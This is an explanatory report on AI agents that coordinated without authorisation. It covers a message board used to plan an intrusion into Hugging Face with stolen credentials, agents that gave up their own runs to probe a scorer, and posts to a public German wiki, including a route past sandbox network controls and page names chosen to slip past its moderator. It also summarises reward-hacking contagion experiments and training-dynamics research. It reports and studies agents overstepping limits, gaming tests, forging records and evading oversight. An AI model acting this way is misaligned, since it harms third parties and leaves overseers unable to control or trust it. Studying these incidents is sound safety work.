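Agents can't rely on a hold or a veto if anyone can post it under someone else's name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an action that agent had not intended. Within about half an hour, a coordinating agent began to sign its messages cryptographically. It published a public key, a number that lets others check whether the holder of a matching secret key wrote a message. Eighteen more agents published keys over the next two hours and 20 minutes, and together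 they signed 429 messages that day.

Signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who that agent was, since anyone could publish a key under any name, or whether it had any right to give orders. Some agents checked the signatures properly, but at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

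At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them, but do not know what it was. By the time a later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July, most of the first group had stopped. The folders remained, so the later agents could still find the board's conventions. They took up signing from the messages they found and sent many more signed messages than the first group had.

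### Agents that gave up their own task

Agents wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could get past the imagined check. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles that answer. On 9 July, one agent proposed that agents leave behind a small program before submitting, which would report to the board when the scorer started. The submitting agent would learn nothing from the report, and a fault in the program could make that agent fail its task.

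Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it that morning, and a few reports reached the board. The agent that had proposed the idea prepared its own program, then decided the risk was too high for so little benefit and deleted it minutes before submitting.

The successor revived the project. It told agents with long budgets to recruit others that had little time left. None of the recruits on 10 July sent back anything useful. Early on 11 July, a dozen or more agents offered help to one promising recruit. After the recruit submitted, its program reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Agents used this to plan more precise attempts.

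Another group wanted to test what would happen if an agent's assigned program crashed and restarted. If the experiment went wrong, the agent could not recover the original program and would almost certainly fail. One agent agreed to try, then asked to wait two hours. A recruiter pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that it was poisoned anyway and that the information would save hundreds of others. The agent reasoned, "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but decided that "fairness says go". The investigators could not confirm that the agent went ahead.

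A third agent had volunteered on 9 July to test whether it could trigger a sandbox reset. It promised to report the result, but its run ended during the test. Within ten minutes, others had concluded from its failure to return that the loss was permanent and had posted warnings not to repeat the test.

Many recruits believed they were giving up little, because they expected the scorer to reject them whatever they did. Before agreeing, one recruit with a very large budget left reasoned that its chances were "maybe already near zero". They were mistaken, so they may have given up more than they thought. The recruiter in the crash experiment had asked the hesitating agent to submit a deliberately wrong answer, although the answer the agents had worked out would have passed.

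Wijk and colleagues found many passages in which agents cited helping their "peers" as a reason, and few direct exchanges of favors. This fits OpenAI's description of its internal research model, whose training it says included persistence and collaboration with other agents. But recruiters also applied pressure, and one recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective." The published passages don't show whether the agents would have volunteered without being asked, and the investigators did not study how training had produced the behavior.

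### Joining, refusing and telling no one

Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems and copy private data. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the board around the peak and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. The share had been about 20% until an agent reported that it could read files on a Hugging Face server.

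The investigators had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 were following a direct assignment or an agreed division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping others. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classification in detail. If it is roughly right, most of these agents joined without orders, because of what they had read about the attack's progress.

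The timing supports that explanation, since hundreds of agents dropped other projects soon after the report appeared. The timing is weaker evidence of how much the board changed the agents' behavior. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and the investigators had no comparable group of agents that had never seen it. The clearest sign of influence is in individual transcripts. In one, an agent noted that an action was outside its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

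Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued, although the second agent had no more authority over the systems than it did. Agents in Philip Ward's software project similarly obeyed decisions that carried Ward's name, but the agent OpenAI describes did not need a human's name to continue.

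Some agents refused. One read that others had gained control of Hugging Face machines and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another decided to stay away after recognising a malicious upload. Others refused only some actions. One agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, but kept using other stolen credentials.

Agents could also use the board's conventions to refuse a plan. One agent proposed using stolen access to send a polite email to a dataset's owner, and asked the team for "CONSENT or VETO". The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the proposer dropped the plan. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators say how many agents refused to take part in the attack, so these cases show that agents could refuse but not how often they did.

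A search of all 1,300 transcripts found no agent that tried to tell a human, and between three and six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another reasoned that there was no user to notify. None of them looked for a way to report. At least one agent called for urgent containment after it saw a secret key in some logs, but it posted the alarm on the message board.

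### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their picture of the events changed with each visit. They began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI's staff and soon had about 285. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the last visit, they received nearly 1,200 transcripts that OpenAI had found through a simple search for the board's folder names.

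To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact step at which the agent wrote the message in 93 cases and the likely author in another six, so the set includes nearly all the agents that wrote on the board. However, many transcripts lack some of the agent's activity because of resets or because the record breaks off early, and they estimate their overall coverage at a little over 90%. The missing parts often include the end of a run, so what agents finally submitted is largely unknown.

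The search found only agents that had used the board, so the transcripts are limited evidence about the rest. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those on the board made up at most 6%. An agent that found its task impossible and stopped, or never looked beyond its sandbox, would not appear in the transcripts.

Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis at a computing cost of about $400,000. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a misleading change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

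GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators estimated its share at about 5%. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could not question the internal research model because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, which drew criticism.

Agents had also tried to alter the records of their own runs to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of this. The investigators found only obvious cases, but more skillful forgeries would have been harder to find.

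These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of messages, their wording and the spread of mailboxes and signatures are based on the copy of the board, which the investigators could compare with the transcripts. Judgments about motives depend much more on the AI model that selected and summarised the passages. The finding that no agent alerted a human falls in between. An AI search could miss a brief thought about reporting but would probably have found a serious attempt, and OpenAI has not reported receiving an alert.

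### Could one long run have done the same?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single long-lived agent probably could not have reached. But they say it is hard to know without further experiments how difficult these milestones were, and they cannot say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The group had far more computation than any one agent. If *n* agents each have a budget *B*, together they can spend *nB*. Comparing the group with one agent that has a budget of *B* would therefore mix up the benefit of communication with the benefit of a larger budget. A fair test would give the same total, *nB*, to three arrangements:

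- one agent that can spend all of it;
- *n* agents with a budget of *B* each and no way to communicate;
- *n* agents with a budget of *B* each and a shared message board.

If the third did better than the second, the messages helped. If it also did better than the first, a group with a board was more effective than one long run. Nobody has published such a test on ExploitGym.

The scorer experiments are the best evidence for the investigators' claim, because a larger budget would not have helped a lone agent there. Once an agent submitted, it could not read the report that its program sent, so another agent had to be running afterwards. But two runs, one after the other, could have done this with a single note in shared storage. Experiments that might end a run also require only more than one run and a record that survives, not a group of 1,200.

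For the other milestones, the claim is more doubtful. Agents built altered versions of many test programs and developed tools that others could reuse. Dividing that work among many agents certainly made it faster, but one agent might have been able to do it with the same total budget. That depends on how well it would have kept track of its work over such a long run, which the transcripts don't show.

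Working together also caused problems. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". On another project, an agent saw two waves of sandbox resets, assumed the next would follow after the same interval, and persuaded others to hurry their plans. No wave came at that time. A lone agent could make the same wrong guess, but it would waste only its own budget.

The mistaken belief that the scorer was strict did much more harm. Agents repeated it to newcomers and warned them that they would be poisoned if they looked at the answers. By 13 July, the group had still not found a general way past the check. A lone agent that worked out its answer and submitted it on the first evening would have passed, unless it too had read the paper and decided to wait.

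## Agents writing to a public wiki, May to July 2026

While some OpenAI agents were leaving notes in the company's package store, others were leaving them on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that OpenAI did not own. Anyone could edit the wiki until September 2026. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents then made roughly 17,000 in a few weeks, mostly to help one another answer timed questions.

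Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the messages in late August and published a report on them at collusion.wiki on 4 September. Von Arx heads Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the researchers think these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had allowed the DSEWiki agents to read the web, so they could reach the wiki without breaking out of a sandbox.

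### Answers needed within 13 seconds

Each agent had to look up a series of statistics online, such as wages in a US state or education figures from the OECD. It had plenty of time for the first round, but KIberblick's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026) lists later limits of 65, 56, 30, 17, 14 and 13 seconds. The researchers do not know whether the questions belonged to training or to a test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes a likely test of hacking ability, but questions about wages don't fit that description.

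Each agent's run lasted less than an hour, and its instructions did not mention other agents. But later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so they needed answers that earlier agents had already found. On 16 June, an agent with 17 seconds to answer posted the figure for Nevada, 20,369. Another agent later reported that it had received the Nevada question with a 30-second limit and "answered 20,369 instantly".

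Both agents marked the figure as confirmed. But the second answered instantly, so it probably had not looked the number up, and its confirmation added little evidence that the figure was right. If the first agent had made a mistake, the second confirmation would have made the wrong figure look more reliable.

OpenAI did not intend the agents to write to the web. The agents' sandbox blocked the usual way of submitting text to a site, but some very old wiki software accepts edits in other ways. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) attributes this gap in the sandbox to a naive assumption about what a read-only connection can do.

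### Notes for agents they would never meet

Many notes were requests. An agent working on workforce questions listed the states it knew of so far (Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan and West Virginia) and asked any agent further along to add the next ones. An agent that knew which state came next could look up the figure before the timer started. Agents also tried to predict the order of the questions by working out how the task generated its random numbers.

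Other notes contained instructions. An agent called SectorAgentFeb16OAI concluded that a run probably ended with the fifth answer. It told others to post their result on the wiki first and then answer within 13 seconds. It wrote, "Do NOT wait until after final." Following this instruction took an agent only a few seconds, whereas some agents on ExploitGym later gave up the rest of their budgets to help others.

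Agents also built tools. One called OpenAIResearchApr23 wrote a program to measure how long its sandbox would last. The program sent a signal to a public counter about every 1.5 seconds, so the final count would show when the sandbox had shut down. The agent later posted a correction because the program had started late and two clocks ran at different speeds. Such corrections protect later readers, but an agent that runs for less than an hour has little time to find its own mistakes.

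Some notes were about getting around restrictions. On 20 June, an agent posted a way past the sandbox's network controls, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Ars Technica reports that agents also discussed attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators.

### Why the counts differ

News reports give several totals for the incident because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
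|---|---|
| About 18,000 | Posts on all six wikis in the researchers' first report |
| About 17,000 | Suspected agent edits on DSEWiki |
| More than 15,000 | Reuters' figure for DSEWiki |
| 14,666 | Edits in the researchers' published dataset, from all the wikis |
| 13,403 | Edits in that dataset from DSEWiki alone |

KIberblick explains most of these figures, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives the 17,000 figure. Lost text may account for part of the gap between the estimates and the dataset. DSEWiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could not recover some of the deleted pages.

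The number of agents is less certain than the number of edits. The researchers counted more than 3,700 names in their report, but the dataset contains 3,103, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board*. Agents chose their own names, so one agent could have used several names and two agents could have used the same name.

Agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and first wrote to DSEWiki on 24 May. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July. The whole episode lasted nearly two months, but the main activity on DSEWiki took up four weeks. About 13,000 of the edits came in the week from 16 June, more than one a minute on average.

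Two summaries in the OECD's database of AI incidents give the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the events began in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts them in spring 2024. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated.

### How agents found the same wiki

The agents posted thousands of messages on DSEWiki, though their instructions did not direct them there. noze explains this with the focal point, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but cannot talk beforehand will each go to the place they expect the other to choose. Agents with the same training tend to try the same things, so they don't need to reason about each other.

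The researchers' search supports part of this explanation. They asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, which kinds of software might accept text under such a restriction, and its suggestions included early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program it listed was the one DSEWiki's software descends from. OpenAI's agents could easily have thought of the same program. That would explain why the agents looked at old wikis, but not why they settled on this one.

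Imitation may explain the rest. Once a few agents had posted on DSEWiki, the next agent to try it would have found their messages and had a reason to stay. The page names also helped. For example, an agent with questions about construction wages from the website Data USA would recognise the page name ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive at once. Nine times, a list of links replaced the usual text on the wiki's front page until someone restored it, and an agent that arrived in the meantime could follow the links to other pages.

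Willison suggests that training could also have contributed. If agents that used the wiki got more answers right, training would have reinforced that behavior, and later versions of the model might have learned to go to the wiki before seeing any note.

The agents' chains of thought could help to distinguish these explanations, but only OpenAI has those records, and the four researchers could see only what agents had written in public. An agent searching for a suitable site would probably have considered or tried several, while one that had learned the address in training would have gone directly to DSEWiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, quotes Byrd as saying that the agents "tried a variety of venues", which suggests that at least some of them were searching.

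### A moderator against the agents

A moderator noticed the new pages on 2 June and began to delete them as spam, working by hand every evening for weeks. KIberblick reports that at the peak, agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted about 100. The published dataset covers 4,584 pages across all the wikis. DSEWiki's front page gives its size as 2,640 pages, the result of 25 years of human work.

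On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach it last, and left a notice telling others where to look if the moderator deleted the original. In July, agents in the package store used "zz" to put their messages first rather than last.

The backup pages probably made little difference. Each run lasted less than an hour, so a page posted in the morning could help many agents even if the moderator deleted it that evening. To stop the exchange, the moderator would have had to prevent agents from editing, which on an open wiki means blocking edits by human visitors too.

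Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides the hosting and software for DSEWiki. On 4 September, he announced on the wiki's front page that anyone who wanted to edit would now need a password, citing heavy activity by AI agents.

### Whose agents were they?

About half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter that broke the story. Names alone are weak evidence because anyone can type them. The network addresses are stronger evidence. Of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSEWiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other companies use Azure too, so the addresses suggested large-scale computing but didn't identify the customer. The researchers also found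 traffic that carried ChatGPT's label.

A more specific clue came on 26 June, when 33 addresses that the researchers attributed to OpenAI visited DSEWiki. Few outsiders had any reason to look at a dormant German wiki that week. It is less clear whether OpenAI stopped the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI, but it had stopped four days before the 26 June visits. Someone at OpenAI may have found the wiki earlier, or the runs may have ended. The burst of edits on 1 July shows that agents could still write there.

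OpenAI first responded in the Reuters article of 4 September. A spokesperson said the company could not respond properly because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share the report. The spokesperson also said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking.

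The next day, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026), the company said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and the Hugging Face episode as a security incident. OpenAI did not say when it had learned about the wiki, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that its officials had known for weeks.

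OpenAI has confirmed that it ran the agents on DSEWiki. The other evidence makes OpenAI by far the most likely operator, but an outsider could not have proved this from the wiki alone.

### The other sites

Within hours of the report, the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller was sharing more sites. Wiedermann-Moeller, who later found signs that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face in May, had given the researchers' data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. A group of volunteers soon had a list of at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not trace most of them to any company.

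Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites and that Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not check every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. Some looked for identical strings of data on DSEWiki and another site. Others looked for messages about the same obscure questions, which is weaker evidence because another company's agents could have received similar questions.

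By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The table shows how well other reports are confirmed:

| Place | What investigators report | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A chemistry teacher's wiki in Massachusetts | Close to 30 edits from May to July, with links to help other agents | The owner did not reply to Reuters |
| Simple text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about a question on cancer in Iowa | Independent researchers only |
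| Link shorteners at two universities | Traces of the same group of agents | Toronto was looking into it; Vanderbilt did not reply |
| Wikimedia's sites | Unapproved edits and notes | Wikimedia found the activity and believes OpenAI ran the agents |

The strongest evidence comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, because it investigated its own sites. On 5 October, it published a list of edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. None appeared on pages that general readers would see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation also reported failed attempts to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that it hosts, and found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

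Agents also took notes about their tasks in Etherpad, but this did not appear to lead to coordination (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The agents on DSEWiki had more reason to answer one another because many of them had the same questions.

Agents from other companies have done something similar. The law firm Steptoe describes cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents in separate runs, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files in a public GitHub repository that later agents used.

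### How a public board differs from OpenAI's own store

OpenAI's own staff had to repair the package store after agents overloaded it in July. On DSEWiki, an outsider spent hours cleaning up, and people lost a wiki that anyone could edit. OpenAI had not contacted Leitner by 9 September. Wikimedia said heavy traffic from the agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May.

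Agents collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them, without the owners' knowledge, to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. Nolan reports that in the process they wrote one person's key into a public log at Vanderbilt University. The researchers said the agents had not broken into a private FBI database.

Anyone could also read and change the notes on DSEWiki. A visitor could have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one or added hostile instructions, whereas a false message in the package store would most likely have come from another agent. An agent with 13 seconds to answer had almost no time to check.

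Because the wiki was public, outsiders could discover what was happening, though it took them three months. The moderator saw the pages in early June but treated them as spam, and only OpenAI could connect them with the runs that produced them. The report by Wijk and colleagues, which mainly covers a week in July, does not mention the wiki.

OpenAI also had less control over the notes left on the wiki. It had cut its agents off from the first message board by rebuilding the package store, but it could not rebuild someone else's website. The researchers restored many of the pages the moderator had deleted, using the wiki's edit history, then removed personal information and published the result. Willison turned their data into a database that anyone can download. An agent with web access could still find copies of those notes after the agents that wrote them had stopped.

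## How habits pass between agents by example and by training

Agents may have started using DSEWiki because they copied messages they found there or, as Willison suggested, because training had rewarded earlier agents for using the wiki. An agent can copy an example only while it is in the agent's context window. Training changes the weights, so every instance of the model has the habit from its first step.

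Copying is easier to study, because a researcher can take a released model, change only what it reads and compare the results.

### Tests that no honest program could pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind on reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, preregistered all 17, fixing the design and analysis in writing beforehand. The experiments cover 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round in experiments with several rounds. They used six commercial models, but at least four in five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

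Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were not allowed to write code aimed at particular tests, and if they could not complete the task, they were supposed to write ABORT and explain. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer.

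In the team experiments, agents could see each other's example through a shared file. After each round, the software running the experiment listed every teammate's code there, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Agents could open the file before submitting.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

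Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so agents took over the idea rather than the text. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
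| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid tested only this one and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Why rejecting the cheat did not stop it

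Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents were much less likely to copy it when the record marked it as rejected, but most still did. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted but that an audit had later reversed the decision and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the tests. It approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

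Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied the cheat. They may have taken the label as permission, and some reasoned that way in writing ("past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable"). They may also have learned from the record how to pass the faulty test, which every correct program had failed. Permission explains why the label made such a difference, but agents also copied a cheat that carried no permission, which the second explanation covers. Both probably contribute. If agents do learn the method from the record, deleting a rejected cheat should protect later agents better than labelling it, but Vaid has not tested deletion.

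Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already showed it as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Where the warning appears also seems to matter. When an honest agent's ABORT message appeared in the record itself, above that agent's code, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the message.

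### One cheat among 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code.

The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After the first round, the agents' own behavior determined who had a cheating neighbor, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments in which Vaid wrote the record, though the two agree. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

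The habit did not last. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Would a note have the same effect?

The experiment closest to a handover between runs gave a much weaker result. Agents first solved a problem while shown either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then received a new problem with an empty record. When both problems came in one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not. With 168 agents in each condition, the seven-point gap could easily be chance.

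An agent summarising a finished problem in a note may leave out how it got past one bad test. The shared record, by contrast, contained the cheating code itself, next to an official verdict. So notes that contain a working method probably spread a habit better than summaries do. The messages in OpenAI's package store contained working methods, with commands and results.

Handover files can also pair a method with a judgment of whether it worked. In Anthropic's routine for long software projects, an agent marks a feature as passing, and the next agent sees both the code and the mark. If the first agent got the mark by special-casing a test, the next agent sees roughly what Vaid's agents saw. Nobody has run that experiment on progress files, but it would be a small change to Vaid's design.

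Even an honest record of failure can push agents toward cheating. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none of those that saw an empty record did. A good progress file lists failed approaches, which saves time when the task has a solution but may lead an agent to conclude that only a trick is left when it doesn't. A note above the accepted cheat saying that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with Luna.

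### What OpenAI found in its training runs

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout Vaid's experiments, but OpenAI's agents wrote their first notes during training, when weights change all the time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces everything the model did in the attempt, including the parts that didn't deserve the score. If an agent found an answer in another agent's note and scored well, it became more likely to look for notes again.

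After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs and found rare cases in which one agent's memory aid led others to collaborate without a messaging tool. Once the behavior appeared, training reinforced it in some models, including the internal research model behind most of the July activity.

OpenAI also measured how often agents communicated without authorisation during one of the training runs behind that model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant as training went on, but the more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

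Cheating also increased over the training runs that led to the internal research model, and in one run agents increasingly probed the systems around them. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score.

OpenAI believes the improvised communication began when models generalized from training with the company's official messaging tool, where cooperation is rewarded. A model that has learned to cooperate there may also treat a note from an unknown source as a message from a teammate.

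This is plausible, but the review cannot show that it is right. Three other changes could have produced the same pattern:

- The model became more capable and more willing to probe its surroundings, so it found more to share.
- Notes accumulated in the package store while training continued, so agents had more examples to copy.
- Agents that used a note to solve a task got a better score, which would reinforce note-reading even in a model that had never used the official tool.

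OpenAI also knew what to look for when it reviewed the records, and it relied on written reasoning, which can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior.

In a controlled test, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the messaging tool and one without. Each copy would have its own storage, empty at the start, and its agents could not use it to reach one another. Afterwards, the researchers would put agents from each copy into a new shared folder and count the notes. If only the copy trained with the tool left notes for others, that would strongly support OpenAI's explanation. If both did, the cause would be something else, perhaps persistence or what the models had read about teamwork before this training. OpenAI has not reported such a comparison.

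### How a rare habit becomes common

Population genetics offers a way to estimate how fast training can spread a habit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that predicts how a model's behavior will change, based on how common a behavior was before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gave it. With one constant fitted on a single run, the method's predicted gains for each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

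In the simplest equation of this type, a habit appears in a share *p* of attempts and has an advantage *s*, and its share grows at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *s* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The odds of the habit, *p*/(1 − *p*), then multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of training. Suppose the odds double each time, and the habit starts in one attempt in a thousand. It appears in about 3% of attempts after five doublings, about half after ten, and 97% after fifteen. Someone reading a small sample of transcripts would probably miss it for a long time. If *p* is zero, the habit never grows, because training can't reinforce something that no attempt contains. A chance event such as one agent's misplaced memory aid can therefore matter by supplying the first instance.

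Training can spread a habit that the reward does not target. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how this happens, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. In the equation's basic form, the average level of a trait rises when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In training, high-scoring attempts take the place of offspring.

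This may help explain why agents write notes as well as read them. Reading a useful note can immediately raise an agent's score, but posting an answer on a wiki usually helps only others, so the agent's own score would not lead training to reinforce posting. Requests for help are an exception, because the writer may get a reply. But if reading and writing both come from a general readiness to treat other agents as teammates, rewarding reading would also make writing more common. OpenAI could check this inference from the general theory by comparing the scores of training attempts that contained only reading, only writing, both or neither.

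### Why varied training may favor general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several models. Companies train models on many kinds of task at once, and an earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training favors reasoning that helps in many environments over skills that work in only one.

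Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100,000 training attempts, split evenly among environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets practiced in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that helps in every environment can still benefit from all 100,000 attempts, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

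The main example of such a strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on that. Meinke (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that could cheat on its tests but refrains because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking. The agents that withheld correct answers in July, in case a scorer read their transcripts, reasoned similarly.

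*Physics of RL* analyzes a mathematical model in which each attempt either uses reward-seeking reasoning or does not. If that reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as specific skills do, it becomes dominant when the environments are varied enough. More variety is needed when the reasoning is rarer at the start. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking approach. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the cost of learning a skill, which could favor either approach.

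Evidence from real training is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one OpenAI model, from different stages of training, that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often followed the grader. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The effect may depend on the model, its training, or details of the method that the project did not match.

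None of this work measured note-leaving, so applying it to notes is an inference. *Physics of RL* mentions that its reasoning could cover other patterns that help in a large enough part of training. Checking shared storage for other agents' results might be one, since it could help with a missing spreadsheet, a protein file or a security test. But it helps only if agents can reach the same storage and one of them has left something useful there. Otherwise, looking for notes wastes time. A developer can therefore remove the habit's advantage by isolating agents during training, whereas almost every training task has a grader.

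### Traits that pass through unrelated data

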